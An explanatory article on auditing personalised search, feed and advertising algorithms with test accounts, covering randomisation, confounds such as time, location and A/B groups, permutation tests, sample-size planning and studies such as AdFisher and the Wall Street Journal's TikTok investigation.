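# Auditing personalised algorithms with test accounts: methods, confounds and the limits of causal inference

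## What a test-account audit is

A test-account audit is a method of studying an online system from outside. Researchers create accounts, make them differ in a chosen respect, and compare what the system shows each one. A test account, also called a sock puppet, is any account or browser profile that researchers create and control for this purpose.

Personalised algorithms choose or order what a person sees according to information about that person. Someone who searches for "pizza" in New York gets different restaurants from someone who does so in Boston, and a video app may fill one viewer's feed with football and another's with cookery. Much of this is convenient, but it also means that a shop can charge some customers more than others, or a teenager's feed can fill with harmful videos, without anyone else seeing it. Companies guard the workings of these systems as trade secrets, so independent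 auditors usually have only black-box access. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to test an algorithm on a set of inputs and observe the outputs.

An input is anything the system may use to personalise. An auditor can declare an age or gender in an account's profile, connect from a chosen place, visit particular websites beforehand, follow other accounts, or linger on some videos and skip the rest. Outputs are what the system returns, such as advertisements, search results, prices or recommended videos. Some inputs, such as a declared age, stay fixed once the auditor has set them. Others, such as watch time, build up during the audit, and each recommendation changes what the account can react to next.

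### One audit from start to finish

Web search is the simplest case, because every account can run the same query. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) audited Google and Bing by creating sets of accounts that differed in a single feature. Every account in a set ran the same 120 queries once a day for several days. The researchers saved each page of results and checked whether all the accounts had received the same links in the same order. Even a small experiment with four accounts would produce 3,360 pages in a week.

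The team repeated this for other features: profile details, browser and operating system, past searches, past clicks on results, and browsing history. Only login status and the location inferred from the computer's internet address made a measurable difference. For every other feature, the results differed no more than they would have from background noise alone.

A feed has no search query to hold constant, so the auditor programs the account's behaviour instead. In *Auditing TikTok’s Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki, Aarne (2022) describes an account on the short-video app TikTok that imitated a frisbee golf enthusiast by watching any video with a matching tag twice and skipping the others. Aarne found three frisbee golf videos in its feed, but an account with a programmed interest in Finnish politics also saw three over the same stretch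 of viewing. Without the second account, the three videos might have been mistaken for evidence that TikTok had responded to the first account's interest.

### Treatment, control, confound and estimand

Suppose two friends compare prices for the same hotel room. One searches on a phone at breakfast and sees £120. The other searches on a laptop in the evening and sees £135. They suspect the site gives phone users a discount.

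In experimental terms, searching on the phone is the treatment, the condition whose effect the friends want to know. Searching on the laptop is the control, the condition they compare it with. The time of day is a confound, another factor that could produce the same difference. The hotel may have sold most of its rooms by evening and raised the price for everyone. If the friends search again at the same moment, they remove that confound, but others may remain. For example, one friend may have booked expensive hotels on the same site all year.

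They also need to decide what they are trying to measure. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is after, stated before anyone chooses a method of estimating it. Here it could be the average difference in price for this room when the same person searches on a phone and on a laptop at the same moment:

Δ = E[Y | phone] − E[Y | laptop]

Y is the price, and E is its average over many searches. A negative Δ would mean that using the phone lowers the price. The friends might instead want to know whether phone users pay less in practice, which is a different estimand. People who book by phone may book later or choose cheaper hotels, so their average bill would reflect those habits as well as anything the site does. Morosini and colleagues define their estimand as a difference between two such averages, with the user's behaviour held fixed.

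### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Auditors may want to know whether outputs are personalised at all, which input drives a given output, or whether the system favours a particular kind of content. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Hannák and colleagues treated the first two separately. To learn how much personalisation real people met, they paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run a list of searches, controlling for time and location. On average, 11.7 per cent of Google's results and 15.8 per cent of Bing's differed because of personalisation. To learn which input was responsible, they used test accounts and found, as described above, that only logging in and location mattered. Location cannot explain the differences among the paid users, since the researchers had controlled for it. Logging in may explain some of them, and so may the long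 personal history that a new account lacks.

A system can personalise results without favouring anything of consequence. Northeastern University's *Study* (2014), a news report on an audit of 16 shopping and travel sites, gives the example of the booking site Priceline. Users who had clicked on or reserved cheap hotel rooms got their results in a different order from users who had chosen expensive ones. But the order did not track price, so the researchers did not count it as steering customers towards more expensive rooms.

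A feed can also favour content without personalising it, for example by pushing the same angry posts at everybody. To detect favouring, an auditor needs a baseline. Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 accounts run by a language model on the social network X in November 2024. Each account browsed both the algorithmic For You feed and the Following feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. Auditors call this amplification, meaning how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in a stated baseline. When the team varied the age, gender or location that the accounts displayed, the average effect was close to zero, although it differed between types of user. An auditor who varied only those three inputs could have missed the amplification.

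### Other ways to audit a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) set out the typology on which later surveys build. It has five designs: reading the platform's code, asking users about their normal use or collecting records of it, scraping, test accounts run by programs, and crowdsourced audits, in which hired people or volunteers replace the programs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six, adding data collection through the interfaces that platforms offer to programmers.

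Sandvig and colleagues doubt that an auditor would learn much from reading an algorithm's code, since no disclosed algorithm will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate illegally. The harm may arise only when the code runs on a particular set of data, so an auditor has to observe the system in operation.

In scraping, a program requests pages in bulk and stores them, without posing as a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used scraping to go through Netflix's web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping can cover an entire public catalogue, but it does not capture how the system's output differs from person to person.

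Data donated by real users does capture that. Nearly 900 American TikTok users shared their viewing histories with the *Washington Post*. In the paper's analysis, which FlowingData summarises, mental health videos were "stickier" than many others. Watching one readily brought more, and they were harder to get out of the feed afterwards. Such records show genuine behaviour, which no test account can offer. But it is hard to work out causes from them, because people who watch mental health videos probably differ from other viewers in many ways that also shape their feeds, and no researcher assigned their viewing habits.

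A platform can avoid this problem by randomly assigning its own users to different versions of its algorithm. In 2021 Twitter published the results of such an experiment on several million users. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the algorithmic timeline favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries named, all but Germany. Outsiders can't match the realism or scale of such an experiment. They also have no say in whether a company runs one, what it tests or whether it publishes the results.

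Test accounts give outsiders some of the same control. The auditor decides exactly how two accounts differ, and the difference can involve matters that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty or HIV status. However, no real person uses the accounts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the result at best a proxy for what individual users do and experience.

### From housing tests to TikTok

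Test-account audits adapt the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the design to internet platforms. They noted that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine usually concerns one company.

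By then, computer scientists had started their own studies. *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (Guha, Cheng and Francis, 2010) looked for measures of targeted advertising that would be reliable despite the heavy noise in how networks distribute advertisements. Hannák's team published the first version of its search study in 2013. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues had already found products whose prices varied with the buyer's location and characteristics, and in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) they used crowdsourcing to study more of them. The 2014 audit of 16 shopping and travel sites found no price discrimination or steering in most of its experiments, though Northeastern University reported significant price differences in some of the cases where it did. XRay, a system for tracing an advertisement back to the email that triggered it,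 also dates from 2014.

Sandvig and colleagues thought American computer-misuse law would make test accounts unworkable in many important cases, and they preferred human testers. Researchers used test accounts anyway, and a review that Aarne cites found 12 such studies published up to 2020.

The best-known audit of this kind is the *Wall Street Journal*'s July 2021 investigation of TikTok, which used over a hundred automated accounts, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The journalists gave each account an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests into the app. Instead, the accounts stopped to watch videos with matching hashtags or images, and replayed some of them.

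The technology site 9to5Mac quotes the *Journal*'s description of one account, kentucky_96, whose programmed interests were sadness and depression. At its fifteenth video, less than three minutes in, the account watched a sad 35-second clip twice. TikTok showed it another sad video 23 videos later. After about 80 videos, TikTok was showing it more videos about relationships. The account swiped past several of these but lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. From video 224 onwards, after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of the videos in its feed were about sadness or depression.

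The *Journal* concluded that TikTok needs only watch time to work out what a user wants. Accounts like kentucky_96 are good evidence that watch time can be enough, but weaker evidence that it counts for more than likes, shares or follows. Testing that would also require accounts that express the same interest in those other ways. TikTok objected that the *Journal*'s accounts did not behave like real users, but the *Journal* found that feeds also narrowed quickly for accounts with diverse interests.

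Aarne tried to repeat the kentucky_96 experiment that November and got a very different result. The new run showed only two depression-related videos, the first at around the 700th video. Aarne took this as a strong sign that TikTok had changed its recommender in response to the *Journal*, and TikTok did announce in December 2021 that it was adjusting the system to diversify recommendations. The replication is weak evidence on its own, because it was a single run in a web browser, without logging in, through a connection routed via Atlanta. Aarne also had to reconstruct the account's behaviour, since the *Journal* had not published a detailed description of its experiments, and chose to watch every unrelated video once, whereas kentucky_96 had swiped some of them away. Aarne's logged-in accounts in Finland also met little or no personalisation, which makes a change at TikTok more plausible,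 if Finland is a fair guide to the United States.

Members of Congress cited the investigation, and eight state attorneys general opened an inquiry into TikTok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, adopted the method too, commissioning a pilot while the Online Safety Bill was still a draft. Ofcom's *Avatar Methodology* describes the pilot, which used accounts modelled on the behaviour and interests of real children under 13. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced regular research from that summer, using accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 to see whether social media and video services serve them harmful content. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), updated in August 2026, extends the practice to checking whether platforms comply with the law. Researchers doing these checks may use accounts that a platform cannot trace to Ofcom.

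## How random assignment turns a difference into evidence of a cause

Suppose a woman reads several websites about drug rehabilitation and then sees an advertisement for a rehab clinic. Her reading may have led to the advertisement, but the clinic may instead be advertising to everyone in her city that week, or the advertising system may have responded to something else about her, such as her age. To find out, she would need to know what she would have seen at the same moment if she had read about gardening instead, and nobody can observe that.

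Watching more people does not remove the difficulty, because people who read about rehab, like those who watch mental health videos, differ from others in many ways. Setting an input deliberately also helps little if there is nothing to compare the result with. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) discusses an earlier study in which Wills and Tatar set the location in their LinkedIn and Pandora profiles to New York City and then saw many advertisements for New York. Wills and Tatar drew no conclusion, because New York is a popular subject anyway and they had no baseline. Their caution was justified, since Tschantz and colleagues found the city's name 2,028 times in 397,361 advertisements that they had collected on a server far from New York.

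### What an outsider can and cannot prove

Tschantz and colleagues took a definition from computer security. A system has noninterference if changing only its sensitive inputs never changes the outputs an observer receives. If those outputs do change, information has flowed from the inputs to the outputs. Here the sensitive input might be a visit to a rehab website, and the output might be the advertisements on a news page.

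Earlier work had shown that no monitor (a program that only observes a system as it runs) can detect such flows. Noninterference concerns the difference between two runs with different inputs, and a monitor has data from only one run. A software tester can solve this by resetting a program and rerunning it with one input changed, but people outside Google cannot reset its systems.

Tschantz and colleagues proved that even an outsider who can send inputs to a system cannot be certain whether it uses a given piece of information. Any record of inputs and outputs that seems to show the system using the information could also have come from one that produces the same sequence of outputs whatever anyone types. No record can prove that a system ignores the information either, because it might react to an input that nobody has tried.

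Their third theorem states that information flows from an input to an output exactly when the input has a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed. An auditor who wants to know whether a website uses some information can therefore apply the methods scientists use to test drugs, accepting a conclusion that is highly probable rather than proven. Tschantz and colleagues call such a study an information flow experiment. The system under study is Google together with its advertisers, because an outsider cannot hold the advertisers' inputs fixed.

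Passive records can reveal causes if the assignment was already random. Recommendation systems and chatbots usually choose content partly at random, and Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that each of these choices is a small experiment. If the operator logs two additional elements of each interaction, the records can show how features of the content affect users, for example whether they keep users engaged. An outside auditor would need the operator's logs to measure these effects, which are separate from the effect of a user's data on the content.

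### What random assignment adds

An auditor creates ten test accounts, has five of them visit car websites, and then checks which of the ten see a car advertisement. Each account is one of four kinds: it would see a car advertisement whether or not it visited the websites, in neither case, only if it visited them, or only if it did not. The auditor cannot tell which kind an account is, because each account either makes the visits or doesn't, and the auditor observes only that one outcome.

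Now suppose that all five visiting accounts see a car advertisement and none of the others do. This could happen even if the visits had no effect, but only if exactly five of the ten accounts would have seen car advertisements anyway and those were the five that made the visits. If the auditor picked the five by hand, there might be a reason for the match, such as their being the oldest accounts. But if the auditor picked them at random, the chance of this match was 1 in 252, because there are 252 equally likely ways to choose five accounts from ten and only one of them gives the match.

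Random assignment makes the differences between the two groups a matter of chance, including differences the auditor has never thought of. The groups may still differ, but the auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce a result like the one observed.

As with the hotel prices, the average effect of the treatment is a difference of expected outcomes:

Δ = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Y(1) is an account's outcome if it receives the treatment, and Y(0) is its outcome if it does not. Nobody can observe both for the same account. Random assignment makes the treated accounts' outcomes a fair sample of what all the accounts would have shown under treatment, and the controls' outcomes a fair sample of what they all would have shown without it. The difference between the two group averages is then a fair estimate of Δ, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across all the accounts. Without random assignment,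 confounds may distort the estimate.

The estimate also assumes that only the treatment differs between the groups after assignment. If the treated accounts spend an hour on car websites, the controls have to wait for that hour so that both groups collect their advertisements at the same time. Accounts must also not drop out more often from one group than the other. X temporarily locked some accounts in the audit by Morosini and colleagues, who checked for uneven losses and found no evidence of them.

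The assumption most likely to fail is that one account's treatment does not change another account's outputs. Test accounts share a pool of advertisements and advertisers' budgets, so a car dealer who spends more of the day's budget on the treated accounts has less left for the controls. An account then has no single outcome "with treatment", because its outcome also depends on what the other accounts did.

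Tschantz and colleagues checked whether this was a real danger. In each of ten rounds, a fresh main browser visited car websites and then collected advertisements from the *Times of India* website. In five of the rounds, chosen at random, seven other browsers collected advertisements from the same page at the same time. The main browsers saw 37 different advertisements in the rounds they ran alone and 25 in the rounds they ran alongside the others. Three repeats showed the same pattern.

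### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test measures how often random assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the five accounts that visited car websites saw 15, 12, 11, 9 and 8 car advertisements, and the five controls saw 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

1. The auditor states a null hypothesis, the claim that the experiment might refute. Here it is that the visits made no difference to the advertisements that any account saw.
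2. The auditor chooses a test statistic, a single number that should be large if the treatment works. The difference between the group averages will do. It is 11 − 4 = 7.
3. The auditor keeps the ten counts as they are but shuffles the labels "treated" and "control", and works out the difference again for each of the 252 possible ways of labelling five accounts as treated. If the null hypothesis is true, every account would have had the same count in either group, so each of the 252 results was equally likely.
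4. The auditor counts how many of the 252 differences are at least as large as the real one. The share is the p-value.

Every treated account had a higher count than every control, so only the real labelling gives a difference as large as 7, and the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. If the counts of the treated account with 8 advertisements and the control with 6 had been swapped, two labellings, including the real one, would have given a difference at least as large as the one observed, and the p-value would have been 2/252, or about 0.008. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

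The p-value measures neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor the size of the effect. If the top account had seen 150 car advertisements instead of 15, the p-value would still be 1/252.

The number of accounts limits how small the p-value can get. With three treated accounts and three controls, there are 20 ways to label the accounts, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.05. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is about 0.014. The early study of advertising by Guha, Cheng and Francis compared only three browsers at a time, and Tschantz and colleagues calculate that a permutation test on three units cannot give a p-value below about 0.17.

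The usual derivation of the test, as in *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017), assumes that units do not affect one another. Tschantz and colleagues argue that a test for whether any effect exists does not need this assumption. If no account's visits affect any account's advertisements, the ten counts would be the same under every assignment, even if the accounts were competing for the same advertisements. Without this assumption, however, a rejection shows only that the visits changed some account's advertisements, and the difference of 7 may not be the effect of an account's own visits.

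Testing whether accounts affect one another requires a different method. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that even if they do not, an account's own treatment may still change its count, so the auditor cannot fill in the count it would have had in the other group. One solution is to choose a few accounts, keep their treatments fixed, and shuffle only the treatments of the rest.

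### Why the account is the unit of analysis

Suppose each of the ten accounts collects 50 advertisements. The auditor has still made only ten random assignments, so the 500 advertisements should not be treated as 500 independent observations. Advertisements shown to the same account also tend to resemble each other. When Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers each reload a page of the *Chicago Tribune*'s website 200 times, at one-minute intervals, each browser received certain kinds of advertisement for a while and then switched to other kinds. One possible explanation is that Google moves users between pools of advertisements.

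An account that happens to be served from a pool full of car advertisements may see dozens of them for reasons unrelated to its treatment. If any two advertisements shown to the same account had a correlation of 0.2, then 50 of them would provide about as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or roughly five, independent ones. An analysis that treats all 50 as independent will make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

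Tschantz and colleagues showed how serious this error can be by running an experiment like the car example 20 times, each time with ten browsers, five of them treated. In a permutation test, the difference in the number of car-related advertisements was significant in 18 of the 20 runs, and in 13 of those the p-value was 1/252, the smallest possible. They also applied the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare proportions, treating every advertisement as an independent observation. With that test, the difference was significant in all 20 runs, with p-values as low as about 10⁻³³.

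Those figures favour the chi-squared test, but they don't show how often each test gives a false alarm. To measure that, the team repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, so any significant result was a false alarm. With a threshold of 5 per cent, about one run in 20 should give one. The permutation tests gave one each, and the chi-squared test gave 12.

Collecting many advertisements per account is still useful because it makes each account's score more precise. When Tschantz and colleagues recorded only whether a browser had seen any car-related advertisement, instead of how many, the permutation test detected no difference in any of the 20 runs.

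Auditors who use regression instead of a permutation test can follow the same principle. Morosini and colleagues recorded more than 200,000 showings of posts on X. When they estimated the effects of age, gender and location, they clustered their standard errors by account to allow for the similarity between one account's results on different days. To compare the two feeds, they grouped the data by persona, since accounts with the same persona behave alike.

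### AdFisher

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, had hardware that could run only ten browsers at once, too few to detect a subtle effect. Running more browsers later would have added noise, because advertisements change over time. To deal with this, their tool, AdFisher, uses blocks of ten fresh browsers that run simultaneously, with five assigned at random to each group. It runs one block after another, and its permutation test shuffles labels only within a block, so it compares only browsers that ran at the same time.

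The team also wanted to find differences that nobody had predicted, so AdFisher trains a classifier, a program that learns to guess which group a browser belonged to from the advertisements it received. The classifier gives a weight to each combination of title and web address, multiplies it by the number of times the browser received that advertisement, and adds up the results. A positive total means one group and a negative total the other. The test statistic is the number of correct guesses. In the larger experiments, AdFisher trained the classifier on 900 browsers and tested it on another 100. Any large set of advertisements contains some accidental patterns, which are unlikely to improve guesses about browsers that were not used in training.

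In the best-known experiment, from May 2014, the researchers used Google's Ad Settings page, where users can view and edit what Google has inferred about them. They set the gender to female in half of 1,000 browsers and to male in the other half. All 1,000 browsers then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India* website.

The classifier identified the gender setting correctly for 93 per cent of the test browsers, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ten blocks allow about 10²⁴ labellings, so AdFisher tried a random sample of one million. The p-value, corrected for multiple gender experiments, was below 0.00005.

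The two advertisements that most strongly indicated a male setting came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The number of browsers reached is more informative, because showings to one browser are not independent. The more common advertisement reached 402 browsers set to male and 60 set to female.

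Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible. The finding also depended heavily on this one service. When the team repeated the experiment in July, the two advertisements were shown only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 showings were to the male group, but the classifier was right only 55 per cent of the time, and the result was not significant. Three other gender experiments, with different websites or without the visits to employment sites, were also inconclusive. The May result is strong evidence that the gender setting changed the advertisements in that experiment, but weak evidence about Google's job advertising in general.

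The researchers also used AdFisher to test whether the Ad Settings page fully showed users what influenced their ads. Half of another 1,000 browsers visited websites about substance abuse while the rest waited. The classifier then told the groups apart with 81 per cent accuracy. One advertisement for a rehab centre called Watershed appeared 2,276 times in the treated group and never in the control group. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any of the browsers. The difference between the groups was also significant in three variations of the experiment. The researchers suspected remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website, because the treated browsers had visited Watershed's own site.

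The page did give users some control. In one test, all the browsers visited websites about dating, and half then deleted the related interest from their settings. The browsers that deleted it received 34 advertisements containing words such as "dating" or "romance", compared with 109 for those that kept it. Two similar tests for weight loss were inconclusive.

### How many accounts an audit needs

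An inconclusive result can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 80 per cent power, an auditor will miss one such effect in five on average.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning a comparison between two rates. With groups of equal size, the number of accounts needed in each is

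n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, for instance the share of accounts in each group that see a certain advertisement. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk of a false alarm that the auditor will accept, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 per cent. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80 per cent. To tell a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent, the auditor needs

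n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

accounts per group, or about 1,360 in all. The gap between the rates enters as a square, so small differences quickly become expensive. Telling 10 per cent from 20 per cent takes about 200 accounts per group, whereas telling 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500.

Many audits are much smaller than this. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a study of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara that used 120 test accounts. An audit with 120 accounts split evenly between two conditions would have 80 per cent power only for a gap about as wide as that between 10 and 30 per cent. An audit can use fewer accounts if it measures something more detailed than a yes or no, such as the share of political posts in several weeks of browsing, because each account's score then varies less by chance. But each additional treatment or type of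 user needs its own accounts. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes choosing a sample size as repeatedly weighing complexity and precision against cost, and recommends simulating the whole study before running it.

Simulation can also reveal effects that a method would miss at any realistic sample size. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of privacy tools using Information Flow Experiments*, Datta, Datta and colleagues fed AdFisher artificial data containing known differences. When the groups had different averages, 40 samples were enough to detect even fairly small differences with 95 per cent power. When the groups differed only in how widely the values were spread, 340 samples gave 5 per cent power, no better than the false-alarm rate. This is probably because AdFisher's classifier adds up weighted counts. If a platform showed an advertisement ten times to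 half of the treated accounts and never to the other half, while every control saw it five times, the averages would match and AdFisher would probably miss the difference.

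## Why identical accounts see different things

Two test accounts with the same settings and history often get different results for the same query. The differences between these twin accounts show how much a system's outputs vary even when accounts are treated identically. An auditor who compares one treated account with one control will nearly always find some difference, and needs to know how much of it would also appear between twins.

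Hannák and colleagues designed the 2013 version of their search study to account for differences between identical accounts. They ran it in autumn 2012, so its figures describe an old version of Google, but later audits still use many of its controls. Every experiment had one more account than it had conditions to test. To study gender, for example, the team created a male account, an account marked "other" and two identical female accounts.

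### Measuring the noise

To compare two pages of results, an auditor needs a number. The Jaccard index divides the number of results that appear on both pages by the number of distinct results on the two pages together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two pages of results is 1 if they contain the same results and 0 if they have none in common. Two pages of ten results that share nine have eleven distinct results between them, so their index is 9/11, or about 0.82.

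The index ignores order, so the team also used edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that turns one list into the other. Turning "a.com, b.com, c.com" into "c.com, b.com" takes two steps, deleting a.com and then swapping the other two. In the 2017 version of the study, Hannák and colleagues instead measured order with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of results that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders and (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, for "a, b, c" and "a, c, b".

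Suppose that identical accounts share 90 per cent of their results on average, while treated accounts share only 82 per cent with controls. Attributing the whole 18 per cent difference to the treatment would overstate its effect, because 10 per cent of the results would have differed anyway and only 8 percentage points exceed the noise.

Those 8 points are an average, so they can't show which differences on a particular page came from the treatment. They are also slightly lower than the percentage of results the treatment replaced, because some of those results would have differed anyway. If noise and treatment act independently, and two accounts share a result only when neither has replaced it, the treatment left 0.82/0.90, or about 91 per cent, of the results unchanged and replaced 9 per cent. The underestimate grows with the noise. If twins shared 50 per cent of results and treated and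 control accounts shared 42 per cent, the excess would still be 8 points, but the treatment would have replaced 16 per cent of the results.

The 11.7 per cent figure for real Google users came from this kind of subtraction. The 200 users each ran 80 searches through a server that the researchers controlled. For each search, the server sent the same query from two new accounts at the same time. The users' results differed from a new account's results more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points. Searches for companies and political topics, such as "home depot" and "human rights", were among the most personalised, and factual questions such as "what is gout" were among the least.

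Hannák and colleagues regard 11.7 per cent as a lower bound, because the users' queries had to go through an unencrypted version of Google with some personalisation switched off. Location explains part of that figure. Users who searched for a chain store got branches in different places, even though all the queries reached Google from the same network address. Google presumably had other records of where they were.

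An overlap figure is hard to interpret without a noise baseline. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) reports an average Jaccard index of 0.58 for pairs of real users who entered the same election-related term on the same day, or roughly six shared results out of eight. The figure was similar for narrower time windows, so timing probably explains little of the difference between users' results. But the figure combines the effect of personalisation with whatever noise identical accounts would have shown.

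### Chance, platform experiments and data centres

Some variation is random and changes with every request. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues confirmed by hand that two travel sites, Cheaptickets and Orbitz, listed hotels in a partly random order. An auditor who ran one search from each of two accounts could mistake the different orders for personalisation. Averaging over many searches reduces this noise.

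Other variation stays attached to an account, as in an A/B test, where a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its site and compares how they behave. This affected the spring 2014 price study on the travel site Expedia, where twin accounts never matched. Two accounts presented as Windows 7 users had a Jaccard index of 0.4, yet one of them perfectly matched an account presented as an Internet Explorer 8 user.

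The researchers suspected that Expedia was sorting visitors into groups by their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a browser. To check, they looked at an account that deleted its cookies after every request. Its results moved between three groups, matching the first 62 per cent of the time, the second 21 per cent and the third 9 per cent. If new accounts fell into the groups in those proportions, two identical accounts would have only about a 44 per cent chance of landing in the same group (0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09²).

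Expedia divided accounts into groups, two of which saw more expensive hotels near the top of the page. An auditor with one Windows account and one Mac account might therefore have accused Expedia of steering Mac users towards expensive rooms, when the accounts were just in different groups. Repeating the searches would not have helped much, since the groups stayed the same for almost three weeks before Expedia reshuffled them. The auditor needed many accounts in each condition, so that each condition's accounts were spread across the groups. Expedia executives later confirmed that the company ran extensive A/B tests.

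The method also detected real differences. Cheaptickets showed logged-in accounts different prices for about 5 per cent of hotels. These prices were $12 lower on average, and the site labelled the discounts "Members Only".

Large websites also run from several data centres, whose copies of the search index or product list may differ at a given moment. If treated accounts reach one data centre and controls another, the mismatch looks like an effect of the treatment. In both studies, the researchers sent all queries for each site to one fixed network address, so that every account reached the same data centre.

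### Location and network address

A website can estimate a visitor's location from their computer's network address. Hannák and colleagues sent identical queries through machines in ten American states and compared the results with those from Massachusetts. The average Jaccard index was 0.91, or about one different result a page, and the average edit distance was 2.12. For the query "pier one", a furniture shop, the California accounts got a local news story about a new branch, while the Massachusetts accounts got a map of nearby shops.

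The estimate of a machine's location can be wrong. In one study, researchers rented 22 machines in Amazon's data centre in Virginia, and Google sent British links to nine of them. The nine had neighbouring network addresses, and the researchers thought a database had probably placed those addresses in the United Kingdom by mistake. If an auditor had run all the treated accounts on those nine machines and the control accounts on the others, they would have found a large, consistent difference that the treatment did not cause.

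Auditors who are not studying location usually hold it constant. One team gave each account its own IP address within a block of neighbouring addresses, so that any effect of location would be the same for all accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) instead used 100 static residential proxies, which pass traffic through fixed addresses that look like home connections, and matched each account's language and time zone to an American location. Proxies let auditors study a country from abroad, but only if the platform places the addresses where the auditors think they are.

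### Time and carry-over

Outputs also change with the hour and the day because news breaks, hotels fill up, and an advertiser may pay only for evening viewers. In the 2013 study, an account's results on consecutive days had an average Jaccard index of 0.9 and an edit distance of 3. Waiting a day therefore changed the results about as much as moving to another state. An auditor who tested Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday would have mixed the two effects.

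Hannák and colleagues avoided differences caused by timing by sending each query from every account at the same moment. If an auditor instead tests condition A on Monday and condition B on Thursday, running twins of the A accounts on Thursday lets the auditor compare the share of political content in both conditions' feeds on the same day.

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 20% | 25% (twins) |
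| Condition B | not run | 26% |

A showed 20 per cent on Monday and B showed 26 per cent on Thursday, a difference of 6 points. But the twins show that A's figure had risen to 25 per cent by Thursday, perhaps because of an election debate the night before. That leaves a difference of 1 point, which may be noise. Timing can also make an effect look smaller. If the twins had shown 18 per cent on Thursday, the real difference between A and B would have been 8 points rather than 6.

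An earlier query can also affect the results of a later one, which auditors call a carry-over effect. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included a page about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii, alongside links for its Boston shop. To find out how long this effect lasted, they searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring". In a second browser they searched only for "touring". They ran this 50 times with different pairs of queries, and tried a range of waiting times.

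When the wait between searches was less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared about seven out of ten results for "touring", and the browser that had first searched for "test" also got pages about Turing tests. The effect of the earlier search disappeared after ten minutes, so the team left 11 minutes between queries, and a list of 120 queries took most of a day.

Carry-over, the effect of earlier searches on later results, can be mistaken for personalisation when treated and control accounts have searched for different things, or for the same things in a different order. Giving every account the same queries in the same order makes the comparison fair, but the results still reflect the earlier queries. Carry-over lasted ten minutes on Google search in 2012, but a video feed may respond to what an account watched days ago, so an auditor may have to start again with a new account.

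### Budgets and competing accounts

Advertisers commonly cap their daily spending, and their advertisements stop appearing once they reach the cap. If an auditor runs the treated accounts in the morning and the controls in the afternoon, an advertisement may appear only to the treated accounts because its budget ran out before the controls started. Running both groups at once solves that problem, but the accounts may then compete for the remaining budget.

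Suppose a local clinic can afford to show its advertisement 30 more times today, and only ten test accounts are left to show it to. If none of them has visited health websites, each account gets three showings. If five visit health websites, and this makes them twice as likely as the others to receive each showing, they get four each and the five controls get two. The auditor measures a difference of two showings per account, but the visits only moved showings from one group to the other. If all ten accounts had visited the health websites, each would again have received three.

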